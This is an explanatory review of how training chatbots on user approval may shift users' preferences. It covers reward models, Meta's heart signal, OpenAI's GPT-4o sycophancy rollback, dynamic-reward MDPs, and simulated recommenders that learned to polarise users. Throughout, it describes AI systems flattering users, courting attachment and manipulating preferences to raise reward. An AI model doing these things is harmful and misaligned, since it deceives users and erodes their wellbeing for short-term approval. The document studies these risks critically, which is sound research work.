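# Training relational AI on user preferences, and how those preferences drift over time

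## What is being optimised, and what counts as drift in a user's preferences?

Relational AI is an AI system that a person talks to repeatedly in a social or emotional way, whether a companion app such as Replika or a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Developers train many of these systems partly through preference optimisation, which means training a model to produce the responses that users choose, rate highly or keep engaging with. The worry is that this training also changes what users want, how much they rely on the system and how well they fare.

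Suppose a user talks to a chatbot every evening. One night she describes a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot replies that her anger makes sense, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. The developer combines her rating with many others to train the next version, which she uses some months later. By then she may want something different from these conversations, perhaps partly because of her conversations with the earlier version.

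Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a user's sense of being in a relationship with an AI matters more than anything the system might feel. They take three features of a relationship from social psychology: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither party is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. Chatbots that forget each session mostly lack these features, but Kirk and colleagues expect personalisation and systems that act on the user's behalf to supply them.

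### From a tap to a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

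The score for "people like this" usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, many thousands of times over. The standard way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $r$ is the score of a reply, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that the rater picks A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

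Two features of the formula matter later. Only differences count: add ten points to every reply and nothing changes, so the score ranks replies without indicating whether any of them did the user good. And $r$, in this standard form, contains neither a date nor a person. If the same rater prefers A in March and B in September, the formula has room for that only as noise around one fixed ranking. (Theorists have built models without this restriction, called dynamic-reward decision processes or DR-MDPs, in which the AI can influence how the person's reward function changes.)

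Developers can train on a tap like the evening user's even though it is not a comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta used heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users give a heart to roughly one reply in a thousand, so the team raised the share of hearts to 10% in a dataset of a million examples. They then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, given the reply and up to ten earlier turns. They preferred hearts to other signals partly because of their link to retention, defined as a user still being active 8 to 14 days after first trying the product. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, against 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations are adjusted for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but they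 do not show that hearts cause users to return. Retention can still influence training through the choice of signal, without being the reward. Han and colleagues list it as a signal to explore directly.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Companies also use such numbers to choose which candidate model to release. Picking the best-liked candidate is also a way of optimising for approval, though a slower one than training on the numbers directly. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its pre-launch tests, and Han and colleagues recommend using their heart-predictor, alongside other checks, to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts.

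None of these signals captures long-term effects well. A comparison judges one reply, or at most one session, whereas the evening user's habit lasts for months. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem because regret, or progress towards a goal, may show only after weeks and is hard to trace to a particular reply. They add that developers rarely measure these outcomes, so training tends to rely on the more plentiful signal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, meaning that the model affirmed users when this was not warranted. The company then acknowledged a similar problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

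### What one thumbs-up can stand for

The simplest reading of the tap is that it records liking, meaning that the reply felt good. Wanting is the drive to seek or continue the experience, and it shows in whether she opens the app again tomorrow. People usually want what they like, but they can also want something they don't like, as when someone keeps checking a feed that has stopped being fun.

Considered endorsement is what a user would stand by on reflection. If asked, away from her phone, whether she wants a chatbot that takes her side against her sister, she may well say no. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking but disdains the habit. They define wellbeing as a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes. It can diverge from pleasure in either direction. An athlete in a hard training session feels discomfort that benefits her, while someone who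 scrolls and snacks all evening may feel fine and know that it does them no good.

A rating does not show which of these produced it, and it may reflect none of them. Han and colleagues found that Meta's users often gave hearts to end a chat warmly, and that replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Return visits are ambiguous in a more worrying way. OpenAI takes them as a sign that the product is useful enough to come back to, but they may also reflect dependence, where users keep wanting and relying on the product even when they like it less or benefit less from it. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to separately measure pleasure just after the reply, return behaviour over weeks, endorsement when users are calm and can see the transcript, and wellbeing through questions that do not mention the chatbot.

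### Drift, and the things that look like it

Preference drift is a lasting change in what a user wants over repeated interaction, whatever its cause. Induced preference shift, which is more troubling, is the part of that drift that would not have happened without the AI system.

Suppose the evening user approved of comforting replies in March and blunt ones in June. Her preferences might have drifted. She might instead have learned that the chatbot's blunt advice tends to be sound, in which case she still wants to get on with her sister and has only changed her beliefs about how to do it. Or she might have habituated to comfort, so that it pleased her less by the fiftieth evening but would please her again after a month away. Or the June ratings might be noise from a few tired nights. Drift is hardest to distinguish from learning, because people also find out what they want by making choices.

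*Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, measured how much people's answers change without a chatbot, which indicates how much noise a researcher should expect. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of child dependents. Each session had 60 choices. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and form the sample. The sessions were only about 45 hours apart on average, according to the paper's extended version (2025).

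When a scenario was repeated, people departed from their own more common answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. Tossing a coin every time would give only about 34 to 38%, because the measure counts departures from whichever answer turned out more frequent, so 20% is larger than it looks. People were most consistent when nearly every fact favoured one patient and least consistent when some facts favoured each patient.

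Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability is more than random noise, because it rose with the difficulty of the scenario, the number of facts a person weighed and the time taken to decide. The link with difficulty rules out uniform carelessness but not noise around a fixed preference, since the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the most flips when two options score nearly the same. The measure also pools repeats from the same sitting with repeats from different days, so a high score could come entirely from inconsistent answers within one sitting.

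Another part of the study gives better evidence of real change. The team fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how well the models agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which same-day inconsistency alone would not produce. The correlation was weak (−0.12), and participants differed widely. Fifty-five gave unsteady answers while their fitted models stayed relatively stable, which is roughly the pattern expected from noise without drift. Another 153 had both unsteady answers and unstable models, and kept changing the importance they gave to different facts. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts over time. Keswani and colleagues admit that choices alone cannot show why, since the cause could be fatigue or people working out what they think.

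The percentages will not carry over to chatbot replies, because they come from lay people making imaginary medical decisions over a week or so. The lesson for study design still applies. A study that asks people once before and once after a month with a chatbot will record changed answers even if the chatbot had no effect. If 15% of answers flip on a same-day retest and 18% flip a month later, only the extra three percentage points could be drift, and researchers would need a comparison group to tell how much of that the AI caused.

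### Do people know what they chose?

A more radical doubt is whether users have stable preferences that could drift. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applies a psychology method known as choice blindness to chatbot ratings. Fifty online participants each picked the better reply from 20 pairs of AI replies. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed them the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swapped trials.

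The experiment shows that people monitor their own choices poorly, at least when the alternative is no longer on the screen. Wu takes this to undermine the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable internal states, but nobody made the same choice twice, so the experiment did not measure whether preferences change. Wu leaves both test-retest stability and long-run drift to future work. The written justifications are weak evidence of some persistence. In about a third of swapped trials, the reasons fitted the reply the person had originally picked, while in a fifth they fitted the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to classify. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, which would count as induced change, but this study did not test for it.

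In a second experiment, Wu flipped a share of the labels in a standard preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting picks fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the problem. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping them on the 30% that were clearest left it largely intact. In the kidney study, people were also least consistent on close calls. If the same holds for ratings of personal conversations, which nobody seems to have checked, unstable answers would be concentrated in the pairs where wrong labels do the most damage and developers are least likely to notice them.

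### The chain from training to harm

Kirk and colleagues call the central worry social reward hacking. In AI safety, reward hacking means a system maximises its reward by a route its designers did not intend. In the social version, an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that increase its short-term reward, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. This can happen without the AI or the user intending it.

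The definition packs three causal claims into one phrase, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

The way to test whether a reward changes a model's behaviour is to vary the reward and hold everything else fixed. Han and colleagues did this by training three otherwise identical models with the heart reward weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Flattery in a released product is weaker evidence of a reward's effect, because several things will have changed at once. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback, memory and fresher data may each have contributed to the flattery in its April 2025 update.

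Showing that a chatbot's behaviour changes users' preferences requires randomly assigning people to different behaviours and following them over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that either sought or avoided a relationship with them, over 20 daily sessions. They set the strength of this behaviour with a steering vector, an adjustable change to the model's internal activity. Their analysis separates the effect of time, which captures changes common to all participants, from the interaction of time with treatment, which captures how far the groups diverge. That interaction is the natural place to look for an induced shift, with two cautions. Both groups used an AI, so the study compares two kinds of chatbot rather than a chatbot with no chatbot. People may also tire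 of one kind faster than the other, which would also drive the groups apart, so researchers need to measure again once the novelty has worn off or the exposure has ended.

To show that a change in preferences harmed someone, a researcher needs a measure of wellbeing that does not depend on those preferences, and ideally a cut-off for harm fixed in advance. Even then, the causal step is easy to get wrong. A chatbot can hurt someone through one piece of bad advice without changing what she wants, and some changes in what she wants leave her no worse off. If a warm chatbot in an experiment both increases people's desire for its company and lowers their wellbeing, both are effects of the chatbot, but the first may not have caused the second. Showing that it did would take something more, such as a version of the treatment that blocks the change in desire and leaves the rest of the conversation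 the same.

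## Why would an optimiser change the preferences it is meant to satisfy?

Theorists can study how reward shapes behaviour before anyone trains a model. A system rewarded for satisfying people can increase its reward by getting better at giving them what they want, or by shifting what they want towards something easier to supply. If its replies affect people's later preferences, and those preferences affect its reward, the policy with the highest total reward may be one that changes what people want.

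### A decision process with a changeable person

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state then changes with probabilities that depend on the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout, as the Bradley-Terry score does.

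Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function depend on a second variable, which the system's actions can alter. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, such as the conversation so far;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, each of which fixes how the person would rate things in a given frame of mind;
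- a set of actions $A$, such as the replies a chatbot could send;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter together;
- a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, one for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$.

The joint transition allows for influence because one reply can change both the conversation and the person. The family of reward functions includes one for the person before the change and another for the person after it, so the same reply can have two scores.

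Carroll and colleagues call $\theta$ a cognitive state, by which they mean anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. They define the reward function under $\theta$ as whatever a current reward-learning method would produce if someone ran it on the person now. Changes in $\theta$ therefore include more than preference drift. The evening user has a different $\theta$ when she is tired than after a good sleep, though nothing lasting has happened to her. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is strange to call a change of belief a change of reward function, but they doubt that existing methods can separate the two.

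An MDP has one total to maximise. In a DR-MDP somebody has to choose which $\theta$ scores each step, and different choices give different totals. The choice closest to everyday practice is the real-time objective:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps whose reward counts, and $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step $t$. Each step gets the score the person would give it at the time. Clicks, hearts and thumbs are scores of this kind. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly maximise this sum. This sum is one of eight objectives they compare.

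Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that one could avoid a new model by treating the person's frame of mind as part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it. They argue that this only hides the decision. If the function scores each step by the frame of mind at that step, it is the same as the real-time objective. It also leaves out people's current opinions about how they would like a system to treat them later, when they may feel differently.

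### A companion that can court its user

An invented example shows how the real-time objective can favour influence. A companion chatbot can send two kinds of reply. A plain reply deals with what the user said, and a courting reply adds relationship-seeking behaviour, such as saying "I missed you today". At first the user rates plain replies 6 and courting replies 2, because the courting seems fake to him. A single courting reply makes him permanently attached, after which he rates courting replies 8 and plain replies 3.

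Over $H$ turns, a chatbot that always sends plain replies earns $6H$. One that always courts him earns 2 on the first turn, when he is not yet attached, and 8 on every later turn, for a total of $8H - 6$.

| Turns | Always plain | Always courting | Courting, scored by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 8 |
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 20 |

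The totals tie at three turns, and courting scores higher from four turns on. Mixing the two kinds of reply does no better. If the chatbot courts him at all, each turn of delay lowers the total by two points, and each turn of plain replies after courting lowers it by five.

Four turns of courting are worth 8 by his original preferences, while four plain replies are worth 24. By his attached preferences, the courting is worth 32 and the plain replies 12. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The real-time objective resolves the disagreement by scoring three of the four turns with his attached preferences.

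Saying that the chatbot influenced him requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which always takes a do-nothing action. A policy influences the person if it gives the possible paths of $\theta$ over time different probabilities from those under inaction. This definition puts the idea of an induced preference shift in a form that can be calculated. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If plain replies count as inaction, there is no incentive at three turns, because the plain policy ties for best, but there is one from four turns on.

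The baseline is harder to define for a real system than for an invented example. For a companion app, doing nothing might mean sending plain replies, sending a random mix of replies, or not existing. The same app could seem harmless compared with one of these baselines and influential compared with another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

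The arithmetic also assumes that an 8 from the attached user is worth more than a 6 from the unattached one. Pairwise comparisons cannot establish this, because they determine only the differences between scores. Subtracting five points from all of the attached user's scores would fit the same comparisons, but courting would then never win. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether one person's evaluations at different times can be compared in this way. Training on hearts or return visits makes the comparison anyway, because a heart counts the same whatever has happened to the person who gives it.

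### What Theorem 1 establishes

Carroll and colleagues generalise this pattern in their Theorem 1. It applies to a finite DR-MDP with deterministic transitions and exactly two reward parameters, the original one in which the person starts and an influenced one. To switch the person to the influenced parameter, the system must take a particular action in a state it can reach, and the switch is permanent.

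The condition compares two long-run averages of real-time reward per step. The first is the highest average the system can achieve if it never causes the switch. The second is an average that some policy can achieve after the switch. If the second is strictly higher, the real-time objective creates an incentive for influence whenever the horizon is long enough.

The system loses points once, when it changes the user's preferences, and gains points at every later step, so enough steps will outweigh any finite loss. In the companion example, the average rating is 8 with courting and 6 without. Courting loses four points on the first turn and gains two on each later turn, so it breaks even at the third. Even if the user found courting so repellent that he rated the first such reply −100, it would still come out ahead from the 55th turn. His initial dislike delays the incentive without removing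 it, so people's existing preferences protect them less than one might hope.

But the theorem is about optimal policies and doesn't cover how a model learns one. It proves that some horizon is long enough but doesn't give its length, and a trained model may fall well short of optimal at any horizon. So the theorem doesn't imply that a model trained on ratings will try to win users over.

Real users also don't meet the theorem's conditions. Attachment forms gradually, differs between people and can fade. If the attachment in the example lapsed after two turns, so that the chatbot had to win him over again, his ratings would run 2, 8, 8, 2, 8, 8. They would average 6, and courting would have no long-run advantage. Whether influence raises the long-run average depends on how long it lasts, which the theorem's assumptions fix in advance.

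An incentive to influence preferences is not in itself harmful. Two of Carroll and colleagues' examples pose mathematically identical problems. In one, a recommender turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then enjoys conspiracy content. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman into exercising, and afterwards she wants the nudges.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

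Carroll and colleagues found earlier writers divided on whether training on short horizons would prevent the incentive that long ones can create. Some recommended keeping systems myopic, meaning that training counts only the immediate reward. Others gave examples of influence arising from one-step training, or argued that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by pointing out that the horizon affects influence in three ways, which can work against each other.

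The training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can be rewarded for. Suppose it takes twenty turns of gradually increasing warmth to make someone attached. A system trained on five-turn conversations never gets that far during training, so it never receives the reward that attachment would bring.

The number of turns that count also determines when influence is worthwhile. In the companion example, the chatbot can make the user attached in a single turn, but this is worthwhile only if at least four turns count. The Bob example works the same way. Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content −100 and later pieces 100, so the influence becomes worthwhile at the third step.

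The remaining effect is that a longer horizon can discourage influence, because it includes later losses that a short horizon leaves out. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so he clicks less on everything the system shows him later. A system will choose clickbait every time if it counts only the next click, but will avoid it if it counts enough later ones. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, and that the test succeeded.

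One-step training is therefore safe only for some people and some kinds of influence. With the original numbers, it protects the companion's user because courting scores 2 against 6 on the turn when the chatbot chooses. If he instead enjoyed courting from the start and rated the first such reply 7, one-step training would pick courting immediately, he would become attached, and courting would then score higher at every horizon. His original preferences would also favour courting, by 7 to 6, so any harm would have to show up in something the ratings leave out, such as what he would endorse on reflection or how his life is going.

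This myopic version may be closer to how chatbot training goes wrong. Carroll and colleagues list standard training of language models on human feedback among the practices that resemble a myopic objective. Flattery can please users immediately, so it doesn't require long-term planning, and OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the flattery in GPT-4o.

Lengthening the horizon would help where harm comes later and is reflected in the reward, but it could also make new kinds of influence possible. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers extend the horizon until clickbait no longer maximises reward, which lets the system discover how to make users addicted. In their numerical example, influence yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, falling by one each step, while leaving the person alone yields a steady 1. Influence is optimal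 only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A companion whose appeal fades would produce roughly this pattern of rewards, and a developer who tested only a short horizon and a very long one would miss the problem.

### What simulated recommenders did

This worry predates chatbots, and researchers first studied it in recommender systems, which choose what to show people and learn from what they click. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might learn to account for its long-term effect on users as well as their current interests. Several teams then built simulated users to test whether learning algorithms would do this.

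*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn to perform that behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour. Short-sighted training leaves the incentive to change users in place but is meant to keep it from being revealed to the learner.

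Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of this. At each step a learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises its reward on the next step by a full point. The learner counts only the current step, so it should always defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. They then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and, at intervals, copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner's own updates still counted only the current step, but when scores were compared, a learner that had been cooperating was also receiving the rewards from its earlier cooperation, so the copying favoured it.

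Even without this outer layer of selection, short-sightedness was hard to guarantee. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, should also have defected when set to ignore the future, but it mostly cooperated in three of five runs. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so cooperating seemed to coincide with high reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with the built-in assumption that showing someone an article on a topic increased their interest in it. Adding population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders whose accuracy was above 60%. Weaker recommenders caused less drift with population-based training than without it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a test on a weak system could miss behaviour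 that appears in a stronger one.

Chatbot developers also add an outer layer of selection when they use ratings and usage to choose which model to release. Krueger and colleagues did not study this choice among a few candidates, which is much weaker selection than repeated copying among twenty learners. But their result shows that a training process is not necessarily short-sighted just because each update is.

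Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, evaluated a recommender's influence on users by the preferences those users started with. Each simulated user's tastes were a position on a circle that could shift over time, and all users began near the same position. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the recommendations to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of preference change.

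The team compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement. The table gives the total value of what users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The rows differ only in whose preferences are used to score the choices.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the user began with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
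| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The top row shows the real-time objective, on which the long-term system is clearly better. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Those preferences would have changed somewhat anyway, so the random recommender stands in for having no recommender at all. The long-term system also does worst when judged by the preferences users would have had in that case. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far.

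When the team added the measures in the lower two rows to the long-term system's training objective, its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28 and its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. In this simulation, much of the extra engagement depended on changing users' preferences. The team acknowledges in the 2022 paper that it chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change them, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence of what happens in real services.

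*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows the learned strategy more clearly. Its recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises his chance of clicking on his own side's articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this simplified rule on studies of polarisation on social media.

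They trained a recommender with Q-learning on five such users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and then ran 10,000 test episodes with each. With the left-wing users, it mostly tried left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter, apparently to identify which user it had. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. After that, the users were more partisan, and the recommender collected their clicks. It exploited polarisation with every user except the centrist. Like the courting companion, it accepted a run of poor ratings to get better ones later.

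In each of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. The results show that learning algorithms can find and exploit users' susceptibility to influence when it exists, but not that real people have this susceptibility or that it is strong enough to matter.

### Would a real system find the strategy?

A serious objection is that real learners may never discover strategies that change preferences, because a strategy can be optimal and still lie outside what training explores. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the optimal policy. They avoided the deep-learning version, which is more practical at industrial scale, because it might have settled on a good and harmless policy even if a manipulative one earned more reward. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues leave open whether current recommenders have discovered how to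 exert harmful long-term influence.

For chatbots, the objection is especially strong against the original version of the companion example. To learn to court a user who dislikes being courted, the system would have to send him replies that score 2, keep talking to him until his ratings rose, and credit the later 8s to the first low-scoring reply. Training that scores one reply at a time cannot do this. Training on longer conversations or on retention could in principle, but it would face the credit-assignment problem that Anderson and colleagues describe.

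The usual answer is that selection on feedback can change preferences without any plan or intention. If people immediately like some replies that court attachment, training makes such replies more common, whether or not anything in the model represents attachment. In Krueger and colleagues' test, selection produced apparently far-sighted behaviour in learners that ignored the future. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define incentives to include side effects. In their extreme case, an objective rewards a system only for acting at random. The objective has nothing to do with the person, but if random behaviour happens to change the person's preferences, then under their definition the objective still creates an incentive for influence.

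This reply is sound, but it widens the claim. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering more narrowly. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not change preferences. In the companion example, the two definitions agree when the user dislikes courting at first. Training would not teach a chatbot to court him if courting could not make him attached, so courting counts as tampering. The definitions differ when he likes courting from the start, because the same training would then teach the chatbot to court him even if he could never become attached. There is still an incentive for influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but under Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition there is no tampering, and the attachment is a by-product of giving him what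 he already liked.

The distinction affects what a developer could do about courting. If courting raises ratings only through the attachment it creates, the developer could remove the incentive by keeping later ratings out of the training signal. But if people enjoy courting from the first reply, this would change nothing, and the developer would have to stop treating immediate approval as a sufficient measure of a good reply.

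## Does training on user approval produce models that court their users?

Training that rewards only immediate approval can still make a chatbot more agreeable. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model. They study agreement with users who are wrong, but their central theorem holds for any feature of a reply that someone can score, including whether the chatbot says it missed the user.

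### How a gap in reward changes behaviour

Developers usually reward a model for high-scoring replies and penalise it for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $y$ is a reply to the conversation $x$, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability of writing each possible reply. The KL divergence measures how far those probabilities have moved from the base model's. A larger $\beta$ increases the optimisation pressure by making the penalty smaller.

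Shapira and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible $\pi$, which has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$, the base model's average of $e^{\beta r}$, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy, $\pi^{*}$, is the best one because the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})/\beta$, and the KL term is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

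Now let $g$ be 1 when a reply agrees with the user's mistaken belief and 0 when it doesn't. The trained model's rate of agreement is the base model's average of $g e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

So agreement rises exactly when, among the replies the base model would have written anyway, the agreeing ones tend to carry more reward weight.

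When the pressure is light, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and $Z$ is close to 1, so the change is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$. Because $g$ is either 0 or 1, this equals

$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the base model's rate of agreement and $\Delta$ is the mean reward of agreeing replies minus the mean reward of correcting ones.

Suppose the evening user writes that her sister hasn't answered a message since breakfast, and wrongly concludes that her sister wants to cut her off. The base model agrees with her in 20% of its replies. The reward model scores every agreeing reply 1.5 and every correcting reply 1.0. That gap is small, since under the Bradley-Terry formula it means raters pick the agreeing reply 62% of the time.

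| Pressure ($\beta$) | Agreement, first-order estimate | Agreement, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 28% | 29% |
| 4 | 52% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a near-universal habit in the model if the pressure is high enough.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident enough in its own knowledge to almost never agree with the error will hardly change, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then small. This protection weakens as $\beta$ grows. If the base model agreed only 1% of the time, the same half-point gap would raise agreement to 7% at $\beta = 4$ and to 60% at $\beta = 10$. Real training might raise agreement less, because it can only reinforce replies that the model produces during training.

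The difference in mean scores can also wrongly predict which replies become more common under heavier training pressure, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose agreeing replies all score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually kind and clear, score 4. Agreeing replies have the higher mean, and training at $\beta = 0.5$ makes them more common. At $\beta = 1$, the few excellent corrections carry enough weight to make agreeing replies less common. Similarly, a few extremely well-liked flattering replies can make flattery more common even when honest replies have the higher mean. A developer who checks only average scores could miss either effect.

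### Where the gap comes from

The reward model learns this gap from comparisons in which one reply agrees and the other corrects. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins. $\Delta$ can be negative even when agreeing replies win more than half of the comparisons. For example, if nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but has the lower average reward.

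Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters could favour agreement. Raters may find it more supportive, even when they don't share the belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the reply that matches it. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, but it matters for relational AI because a user rating replies about her own sister has more at stake than a paid rater comparing replies about someone else's.

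To see how common the gap is, the team took factual questions from standard test sets and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer ("but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

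That also means correction earned a higher reward than agreement on most prompts, so training on that reward should make a model more honest there. The team checked this with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored it above correction and fell on the others. This is a fairly gentle test, because a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to pick it. But the team had measured the gap in scores on a different model's replies, so the result shows that the gap carries over. They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' errors more often than the version without it.

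The supportive and accurate replies came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been responding to style. The questions were also about facts, such as whether muscle turns into fat, and the reward models were small by commercial standards. The results on agreement can't show whether reward models favor courting, because a rater might enjoy being told she is right and still find a chatbot's declarations of affection creepy. Someone could run the same comparison for courting by scoring replies with and without "I missed you". Whichever version scored higher would indicate whether light training pressure would push models toward courting or away from it.

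### Training on simulated thumbs

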